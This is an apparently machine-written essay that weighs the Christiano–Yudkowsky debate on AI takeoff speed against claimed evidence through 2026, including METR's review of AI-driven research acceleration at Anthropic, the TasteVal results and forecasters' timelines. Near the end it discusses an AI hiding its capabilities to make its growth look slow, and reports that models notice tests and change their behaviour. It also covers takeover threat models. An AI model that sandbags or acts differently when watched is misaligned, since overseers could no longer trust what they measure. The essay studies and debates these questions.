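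Someone who found an agent useless for a particular job in January could therefore find it dependable in December, even though the horizon had followed its trend throughout. That person would see what looks like the leap Yudkowsky had in mind, while anyone who kept testing the agent would have seen it succeed sometimes for several months in between. Those months are much more warning than the hour in Yudkowsky's example of the near-critical pile, and they fit the continuity camp's view that a slightly worse system usually comes first.

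Steady growth in time horizons could still lead to a sudden change. Cotra notes that a one-hour task is hard to split up, while a project lasting months can nearly always be divided among several people. If the same holds for AI, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks might be able to keep making progress on projects of any size, with some acting as managers and others as workers. Time horizons would then quite suddenly stop mattering. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because dividing up a six-month project well might take two months, but she thinks it could work for many software projects. GPT-6 Astra's time horizon at 50% reliability is about one doubling short of 80 hours.

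The verdict is *favours continuity*. Christiano forecast a sequence of gradually better assistants, and for five years that is roughly what developers released. Yudkowsky treated this as one possibility alongside stagnation and a leap. Neither stated odds, but if Christiano had given gradual improvement 80% and Yudkowsky 50%, the outcome would be about 0.7 bits of evidence for Christiano's view. For part of 2026, METR's tasks were too easy to have detected a jump.

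## Did AI begin to speed up AI research before it could do that research alone?

AI began to speed up AI research before it could do that research alone, at least at Anthropic. By late 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier. Outside investigators thought AI was the main reason, although people still directed the research. Christiano had expected such a partial speed-up, while Yudkowsky had expected little time to pass between AI that is mediocre at improving AI and AI that is great at it. The size of the speed-up is uncertain, and the speed-up is weak evidence about what will happen once AI needs no human help.

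### What each side expected

Christiano wrote in his 2018 essay that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the gap might be a month, or even an hour. When Christiano raised the idea of AI doing all AI research, Yudkowsky said it sounded like something that happens after the end of the world, but he didn't want to be definite until he understood what Christiano meant. He also said he wouldn't be surprised if the decisive prototype came from people who had never used AI to automate much of their research.

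Christiano said AI would automate AI research gradually. To meet his test, AI must double the whole field's rate of progress, even with the delays people still cause. Halving the time needed to write one paper doesn't count. He accepted that he would be wrong if human gatekeepers kept the field from ever reaching that point. He also thought a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI for research and then one day changed their minds.

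He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was about as fast as they were. He asked why this should happen only once AI could double its abilities in ten seconds, rather than when doubling them took a year.

### Two toy models

In Christiano's gradual model, research speed doubles in 12 months, then again in 6, then in 3, and so on, so infinitely many doublings would take 24 months in total. After *t* months, research runs at 24/(24 − *t*) times its original speed. The model therefore also ends in a runaway, but a year after the first doubling is complete.

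In Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile, runaway growth starts once the multiplication factor passes 1. How suddenly it grows depends on how long each generation takes. At a factor of 1.001, a reaction needs 1,000 generations to grow 2.7-fold. That growth would take six weeks if a generation of AI improvement took an hour, and 83 years if it took a month.

The two models are more similar than they appear. Suppose each unit of human research leads AI to do *k* further units, each of which leads to *k* more. The total is 1 + *k* + *k*² + … = 1/(1 − *k*). If *k* rises steadily from 0 to 1 over 24 months, the result is exactly Christiano's series.

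| Month | Multiplication factor *k* | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 18 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 21 | 0.875 | 8 |
| 24 | 1 | No limit |

The disagreement is therefore about how *k* rises. Christiano expected many small improvements to raise it, while Yudkowsky thought a new kind of system might raise it from a low value past 1 almost at once. Physicists had warning before the Chicago pile's reaction started, because they counted neutrons as they added layers and used the counts to predict which layer would start it. But they understood the theory of the pile, and nobody has an equally good theory of AI research.

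### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The best evidence on how fast *k* has risen comes from METR, whose staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on unreleased models, computing power and staffing. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) reports that scores on this index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and about 29 afterwards. The earlier rate is close to the 14 points a year that Epoch AI found for reasoning models.

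METR estimated the ratio at 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The ratio falls to 1.4 when they include other developers' models. They suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might be too low, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than rivals' models.

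The shape of the curve also depends on which models it includes. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one step up at Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. That reading does not fit once the internal models are added.

AI's share of the speed-up is a guess. METR thought that other factors had probably contributed in late 2025, but that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. Lorica (2026) adds in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's staff were confident that faster growth in training computation was not the explanation. Outsiders can't check these judgments because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative,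 to avoid helping other developers.

The index also mainly covers tasks with clear answers, and the investigation covered one company. Christiano's test was about the whole field, so his first doubling has not yet happened.

### What the laboratories measure themselves

Laboratories often report how much of their code AI writes. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI was generating more than a quarter of Google's new code, and AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. But researchers also choose questions, wait for experiments and interpret results. If programming takes half of a researcher's time, an AI that did all of it instantly would at most double the researcher's speed.

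In a late 2025 survey, heavy users of AI at Anthropic reported a median twofold gain in productivity. METR (2026) reviewed a survey of this kind in May and thought it provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were badly framed, and people estimate their own gains poorly, as METR's 2025 trial with developers had shown.

According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." Its private report added that the speed-up might plausibly have passed that factor. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

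The factor matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold, which is met if progress is running at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

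### TasteVal

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models design experiments and learn from the results, a research skill that counts of code don't measure. It used eight open-ended problems in AI development, such as selecting training data. The model being tested proposed experiments, and the same coding agent each time, Claude Opus 4.8, ran them and reported back. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one Nvidia H100 chip.

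Twenty-four recruited experts also worked on the problems through the same coding agent, but could not use AI to design or interpret experiments. The best human attempt at each problem was the standard. If a model needs 20 hours to match a score that took the expert 40, its multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. On average only three experts attempted each problem, so this doesn't show that the model is better than the best of 24 people.

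The multiplier doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3.0 months after that. Recent models reach an expert's result much sooner, but the quality of the models' final solutions, regardless of how quickly they found them, doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

The models also made mistakes that experts avoided. In the strongest human attempts, the experts first measured how much scores varied by chance, then ignored improvements smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be due to chance.

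None of the 540 classified model solutions contained a truly new idea, and most of the better ones combined published methods. But the experts didn't invent anything either, so the lack of new ideas may be due more to the limit of 40 hours on one chip than to the models.

TasteVal doesn't test the choice of which problems are worth solving. Anthropic's researchers came closer to testing that choice, using 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic estimates that a human researcher agrees with a panel's preferred proposal 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5, the best model they tested, agreed 60% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. AI may therefore be better than experts at running a project but still worse at choosing one.

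### Does computing power limit the gain?

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster researchers must be working if AI has doubled the pace of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. Progress comes from larger training runs and better algorithms. If each used to contribute half, and training runs keep growing at the old rate, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double.

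Finding better algorithms takes researchers and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of each, so tripling the rate with the same computing power takes nine times the labor. Faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so she guesses that researchers now need a tenfold speed-up. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

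Cotra's figure assumes that AI caused the whole speed-up, which makes the match less reassuring. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. He uses a formula in which progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45. If both grow by the same factor, labor supplies 55% of the combined gain, measured in logarithms. Applying that share to METR's 80% would make AI directly responsible for about 44% of the acceleration, and Tadepalli also concludes that AI's share is below half. On that basis, AI alone made Anthropic's progress about 1.4 times as fast.

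His argument shows what Anthropic had reason to do, but not whether it did so, because the company doesn't publish how much computing power its experiments use. AI would also still be the indirect cause if its help made the extra chips worth buying. Even so, the same formula implies that speeding up researchers without adding computing power brings diminishing returns, with a hundredfold rise in labor making algorithms improve only about 13 times as fast. Better experiments ease this limit by getting more out of each chip, which is why TasteVal matters to forecasts.

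### How the forecasters changed their minds

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's group, has changed its mind twice about how much AI would speed up research before automating it. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* put full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected a smaller speed-up beforehand. By August 2026, Kokotajlo gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. The group defines this as AI that a company would choose over the best human researchers if it could have only one or the other.

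METR's report changed that forecast within days. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the *AI 2027* scenario. Their most aggressive forecast from August had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, was also surprised, having expected a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

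Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028. They reached these dates by extending several trends.

| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up now | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent growth of AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
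| Extending the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extending staff's own estimates of their speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The methods agree partly because several depend on data from Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues warn that self-reports may be too optimistic, and their full model gives later dates if the speed-up in May was only 1.2 times.

Those two speed-ups, 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November, happen to fit Christiano's toy model closely. In that model, the inverse of research speed falls by 1/24 each month, or 0.25 in six months. The inverse of the two speed-ups fell by about that much, from 0.83 to 0.59. If it kept falling at that rate, it would reach zero in early 2028.

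But two points can't confirm a curve, and small errors change the projected date a lot. Taking 80% of the speed-up at the low or high end of METR's range, instead of at its central estimate, gives 1.24 or 2.6 for November. If the May figure stays the same, the inverse would reach zero in 15 years using the low end, or in five months using the high end.

### The last stage

People may slow research most just before AI replaces them. If AI does 90% of the work almost instantly and people do the rest at their old pace, research can run at most ten times as fast as before. At 99% the limit is a hundred times, and at 100% there is no such limit. Replacing people in the last few tasks could then produce a jump even if automation had been steady.

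In 2018, Christiano expected that by the time people left AI research entirely, they would be adding only modestly to its output, because developers would already have found ways to work around them. Yudkowsky thought this had little to do with his view, which was about an AI reaching a kind of general ability that earlier systems lacked. The evidence from 2026 can't settle either point, because no laboratory has yet removed its researchers. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, but that judgement is about the period before full automation, not after it.

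The verdict is *favours continuity*. AI that can do only part of AI research has been speeding it up for at least six months, longer than the month or hour that Yudkowsky suggested. He could reply that today's models help people do research rather than improve themselves, so the period he meant has not begun. If superintelligence follows within weeks of full automation, Christiano will have been right about the period before full automation and Yudkowsky about what happened after it.

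## Which side gained credibility, and why do observers disagree?

Observers who have reviewed the specific predictions tend to put the continuity side slightly ahead for the years before AGI. Discontinuity proponents mostly reply that those years were never a test of the disagreement. Neither Christiano nor Yudkowsky seems to have changed sides, but both have revised their views. Yudkowsky now says that AI took longer than he expected to move through the human range of ability. Christiano now thinks superintelligence could arrive within a year, while the world economy is still growing at about 3%.

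### A quick tally from 2025

In August 2025, Buck Shlegeris discussed Yudkowsky's old picture of intelligence, which places a village idiot and Einstein almost side by side, on the forum LessWrong. Shlegeris runs the AI safety organization Redwood Research and once worked at MIRI. He had understood Yudkowsky to mean that within days, weeks or months, AI would go from being nearly useless at intellectual work to being able to overpower humanity. He thought many of MIRI's forecasts made sense only on that reading, and wished everyone had been clearer at the time.

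One commenter thought it was too soon to call the picture a mistake, because the best language models could barely reason until late 2024 and two of them won olympiad gold eight months later. The commenter argued that the picture would have held up well if AI passed the greatest human scientists within another couple of years. Someone pointed out in reply that Yudkowsky had told Hanson he meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades." Scott Alexander had once described a hard takeoff as an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and has proved the Riemann hypothesis by 1 February. AI helped to prove it in November 2026, more than two years after the first reasoning models.

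Yudkowsky confirmed in the thread that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from "apparently a village idiot" to "apparently Einstein," but he did not withdraw his claim that there is a vast space above Einstein. His admission gives Christiano some credit for forecasting that AI would move slowly through the human range. That forecast had been hard to score because Yudkowsky hadn't said what he expected. Yudkowsky made the admission after the event and gave no number, so nobody can say how much credit Christiano deserves.

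Another commenter reread part of the 2021 transcript and thought Christiano looked "mildly better" because he had predicted more revenue, investment and economic impact before AGI, and smoother improvement in coding. The commenter counted Nvidia against him, though only as an aside, and credited Yudkowsky with winning the olympiad bet. He or she also found the comparison hard because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions.

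Others in the thread doubted that the predictions could be judged yet. They argued that takeoff had not begun, because Christiano had defined slow takeoff by doublings of world output and AI had hardly affected output. One commenter replied that it had begun, because AI was already fairly general and was speeding up programming and mathematics, though under conditions that nobody had modeled.

The best objection to calling Christiano the winner rests on his 2018 essay, which said that weaker AI would transform the world before incredibly powerful AI arrived. The world of 2025 was plainly not transformed, so anyone who thought takeoff had started, or who expected superintelligence within a few years, was describing what Christiano would call a fast takeoff. The person who made this argument held neither view. The objection has become stronger since then, because forecasters now expect superintelligence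 sooner while world economic growth has stayed ordinary.

### Yudkowsky against Hanson

Yudkowsky thinks the years since 2008 have supported him against Hanson more than he expected. In 2021 he wrote that reality had landed "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer" on the spectrum between their views. He was surprised that such simple systems could generalize and that they improved so fast with more computing power. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that in 2017 learned Go without studying any human games and played better as a result, whereas Hanson had thought that accumulated knowledge would matter a great deal. Hanson replied that this was very small evidence, because his view had always allowed narrow tools to advance quickly without such knowledge.

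*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023), a LessWrong essay, reviews the predictions both men made in their 700-page debate. It finds five that are fairly easy to judge and concludes that Hanson did a little better.

Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, the hand-built database of facts, was a dead end, and that AI would probably come before copies of human brains. Hanson was right on three other points. He expected AI designs to converge, which would make it easy for one system to use what another had learned. Yudkowsky argued that even two AIs with the same design would have thoughts "effectively written in a different language," but developers now routinely reuse one network's learned knowledge in another. Hanson also expected an improvement to one AI to help others, as improvements to the transformer do. He gave hardware much of the credit for progress, while Yudkowsky guessed that a desktop computer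 from 2008, or even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a person's.

The result depends on how much weight each prediction gets. According to the essay, the two predictions about sharing mirror each other, so a reader could reasonably count them as one. The table shows the result of doing that, and of also counting Cyc double because the two men disagreed about it so sharply.

| Prediction | Who was right | One point each | Sharing counted once | Cyc also doubled |
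|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyc is a dead end | Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AI comes before brain copies | Yudkowsky | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AIs can easily use what others have learned | Hanson | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Improvements to one AI help others | Hanson | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Progress needs vast computing power | Hanson | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Yudkowsky–Hanson** | | **2–3** | **2–2** | **3–2** |

The essay would give more weight to computing power than to Cyc, which puts Hanson ahead again. That seems right, because computing power affects whether one small project could suddenly get far ahead of the others. Algorithms have mattered more since 2023 than the essay allowed, but the leading laboratories still need vast data centers to train their models.

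Some of Yudkowsky's claimed successes are hard to find in the record. He has said that Hanson thought something like GPT-3 should not exist, and that he had argued at the time that people can design cars without a special part of the brain for it. The essay reports that a search of the debate for "car" and "cortex" did not find that argument. Yudkowsky had said something similar, that an AI able to replace a person in one demanding job would be able to learn many others, but that claim is about how broad an AI's abilities would be, not how simple its design would be.

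AlphaGo Zero is also only part of the evidence on human knowledge. DeepMind's later program for the video game StarCraft II started from records of human play, and language models learn from a large share of everything people have written. A reviewer of the essay wrote of such disputes that a prediction may have been astrology all along if people still argue about whether it came true after its time is up.

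### Yudkowsky's longer record

Ben Garfinkel's 2022 critique, *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, goes back further than the Hanson debate. In 1999, when Yudkowsky was about 20, he expected nanotechnology to arrive suddenly by 2010 and to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel's overall impression is that a dramatic and confident belief about technology has guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He thinks the older beliefs turned out wrong and the unresolved ones look overconfident in hindsight.

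By 2022, Yudkowsky was saying that misaligned AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues only that people should not defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time. This could be good advice even if Yudkowsky is right about takeoff.

Garfinkel's list also included Yudkowsky's confidence that AI progress would be extremely discontinuous, confined to one project and achievable with little computing power. One respondent called that opinion approximately correct and still expected highly discontinuous progress. Garfinkel and the respondent disagreed about whether the prediction had failed or had yet to be tested. The part about computing power had largely failed, but the discontinuity that Yudkowsky cared about had not yet happened.

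The same reply originally included the claim that Christiano thought Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad, which its author later corrected. Christiano disagreed with Hanson on some points, but thought Hanson looked better than Yudkowsky on discontinuity and competition.

### Does gradual progress undercut the case for doom?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Several reviewers thought steady progress had weakened their case.

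The book claims that humanity gets only one try at aligning a superintelligence. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk*, thought this claim depended on an unstated assumption that a sudden jump would produce AIs so unlike today's that work on current systems is irrelevant. If progress is gradual, researchers can learn from each system before they build the next. The philosopher William MacAskill also found no good case for a sudden leap, though he thought AI might still go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years.

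Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the argument doesn't need a sudden jump. He argued that however smoothly AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried, and people will not have been able to test how such a system behaves when it really has the chance.

Harms is right that even smooth progress involves a first system that could take over, but smoothness does affect how well people can prepare for it. If the last system that could not take over is very similar to the first one that could, tests on the earlier system provide useful evidence about the later one. But if AI goes from one to the other in a week, nobody will have time to use that evidence. So the dispute over the book depends on the speed of the last stage, which Christiano and Yudkowsky were also arguing about in 2021.

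### What Christiano says now

Christiano now describes the danger of AI in terms that readers of the 2021 debate might have expected from Yudkowsky. In November 2026 he gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual Toronto series organized by the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) quotes him as seeing "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years." By takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

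The following week, Christiano said on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the risk of AI takeover in the next year is nearer 10% than 1%, and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation but spoke as a private citizen. He wants laboratories to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft, and said of that work, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

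These dates are very different from the ones Christiano used to give. When he made the olympiad bet, he put the chance of transformative AI by 2040 at 25%. But Mowshowitz (2026) thinks, in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, that apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is remarkably close to the one he might have described in 2016. Christiano said he was "generally very happy" with many of his past predictions about AI.

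He also said there was "very little chance" of a transition that "looks smooth." He meant that society was very unlikely to get through such a rapid change without things going badly wrong, not that AI would skip the intermediate steps, so the remark was not a concession on continuity. An intelligence explosion also fits his old model, since he had always expected AI to double the speed of research at ever shorter intervals.

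His numbers imply a change in the economic half of his view. If superintelligence arrives by the end of 2027 and soon doubles world output, takeoff will be fast by his definition. He used to put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. His figure for the next 12 months alone could account for nearly all of that, and he thinks much of the takeover risk lies further out. So unless he expects superintelligence to take several years to affect output, his estimate for a fast takeoff should now be above one in three. This is an inference from his dates, and he has not said it himself.

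### What Yudkowsky has conceded

Yudkowsky's clearest concession is about AI's climb from the level of a village idiot to that of Einstein. He made a less direct one earlier, in 2021, in the same passage where he claimed to have got the better of Hanson. He said that AI might reach interesting levels above human ability by scaling alone, without the recursive self-improvement he had once thought necessary. That made it more plausible to him that AI could stay for a while at levels short of superintelligence.

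AI researcher Richard Ngo asked Yudkowsky how much Christiano's arguments for substantial progress before takeoff had changed his views. Yudkowsky said he didn't remember being swayed by them at all, but that AlphaZero and the deep learning revolution had swayed him a lot.

He also strongly predicts that AI will take off once it gets well above the level of John von Neumann, one of the most gifted mathematicians of the 20th century. He is less sure the further below that level an AI is, but he warns that this uncertainty isn't evidence that takeoff must wait that long. Perhaps only a system far above von Neumann's level that failed to take off could contradict his main claim, so nothing that has happened by December 2026 does.

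### How much should silence cost?

Some discontinuity proponents don't think the record so far discredits them. One argued that both sides deserve equal credit because their models predict much the same for the near future, and that the evidence that would distinguish them would come later, when everyone may be dead. This person readily accepted that being alive in 20 or 30 years would count against the discontinuity side. Another, asked for concrete forecasts, expected AI to look great until it exploded, and compared the request to being asked to predict the cryptocurrency exchange FTX before it collapsed.

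That defence doesn't work for anyone who also claims that recent events have supported them. Yudkowsky himself held that people earn a reputation by making bold predictions that come true. His examples in 2021 were Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, who said he would master Go and did, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, who predicted that simply making language models bigger would keep working.

Forecasting more gives a person more chances to be wrong, so comparing track records can favor whoever said less. Someone who gives ten events an 80% chance each, and sees seven happen, beats a rival who gave every event 50% by about 0.8 bits. If only six happen, the rival wins by 1.2 bits, although the forecaster was right more often than not. The significance of Christiano's mistake about Nvidia therefore depends partly on how Yudkowsky would have done on the same question.

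### Pace or smoothness?

People who judge the debate by how fast AI has improved tend to reach a different verdict from people who judge it by how smoothly it has improved. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group that overestimated it. Readers would have done well to assume that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

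Christiano did badly at predicting the pace of AI progress, and anyone who thinks of him mainly as the person who said AI would take decades will think he lost. But Todd's comparison, like the olympiad bet, is weak evidence about whether that progress was smooth.

Mowshowitz writes that what matters is what happens next, not past predictive failures (*Quickly, There's No Time*, 2026). He adds that observations of the past are noisy, and that small differences in how fast things accelerate can greatly change when something happens. That is a good reason not to rely heavily on anyone's predicted dates, but a less convincing reason to ignore the record altogether, because people still have to decide whose warnings to take seriously.

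### Different starting points

Two people can agree on every result so far and still disagree about whether AI will make a sudden jump, because they started from different probabilities. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, used AI Impacts' collection of past technologies to estimate how often a technology develops with a large jump, and got 24%. Rohin Shah, the DeepMind researcher, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5% before allowing for doubts about his own reasoning. He argued that the field was 60 years old, so researchers had probably found the easy gains, and he saw nothing in AI like the entirely new physics behind nuclear weapons. He also argued that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction, and so less likely, than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

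One bit of evidence for continuity would lower the first estimate from 24% to about 14%, and the second from 5% to under 3%. Both people would have halved their odds, but their estimates would still differ by a factor of five. The verdicts from 2021 to 2026 mostly provide less than one bit of evidence each, so they can't bring such estimates much closer together.

### Does the middle tell us about the end?

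The deepest disagreement is about whether good forecasts for the years before AGI are evidence about what follows. A commenter on the 2021 transcript imagined a world in which the Large Hadron Collider really could create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. That world's economic history could look just like ours, so smooth growth and the collider's small share of world output would not show that it was safe. Christiano answered that he was predicting relatively continuous improvement in AI's performance, and had never claimed that AI was safe or even that the risk would emerge gradually.

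Astral Codex Ten uses computer chips to describe Yudkowsky's main reason for expecting the trends to break. Chips improved at a steady rate for decades because people working at human speed were improving them, so the trend is weak evidence of what would happen if much faster minds replaced those people. Engineers once needed a year and a half to double the density of transistors. Minds running a million times faster than ours could do that much thinking in about 47 seconds, though experiments and factories would slow things down.

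The trends could also mislead if AI systems hide what they can do. Scott Alexander imagines an AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that could destroy humanity. Its best strategy would be to seem less capable than it is for a year, making growth look slow. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, reports Christiano's warning about a related danger, that AI systems can notice when people are testing them and that some already adjust their behavior.

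Christiano replied to the argument about chips that AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come first, and that people will see its effects. The partial speed-up at Anthropic in 2026 supports this. If superintelligence grows out of the same methods as today's models, developers are already on the path to it, and the speed-up is stronger evidence than it would be if superintelligence needed a new idea. Since Yudkowsky has admitted that scaling alone might pass human level, the years before AGI are more relevant to his view than they were in 2008.

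In a later thread, a discontinuity proponent acknowledged being "mildly surprised" by how smooth progress had been. But the jump was always supposed to come when AI could do AI research itself, and this person would still have bet at two to one that the central predictions of Christiano's 2018 essay would fail, a bet that breaks even at a two-in-three chance of failure.

### Disagreements about the question itself

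Some observers think the words "fast" and "slow" cause much of the disagreement. Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, calls Christiano's four-year test arbitrary. In *thomas larsen's shortform*, he objects that people attach other ideas to a slow takeoff, such as that the public will wake up to AI or that alignment will be easier. He would rather people say when they expect a particular milestone, or how much time they expect between two milestones.

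Ajeya Cotra thinks takeoff speed now explains most of the remaining disagreement about how dangerous AI is. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026), she suspects that many people who aren't worried expect AGI soon but think it will take a very long time to change the physical world. She suggests asking them to suppose that in 2028 AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers in fields such as batteries and robotics, and to estimate how many years of progress at the old pace those fields would then make each year. People who answer "two" and "a hundred" have a real disagreement, even if both say they have short timelines.

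Forecasts with dates are already easier to compare. In a conversation reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster, disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%, and Erdil at around 20%. If it happens, Kokotajlo will gain at least 1.3 bits on Erdil on a logarithmic score. If it doesn't, Erdil will gain at least 0.7 bits on Kokotajlo.
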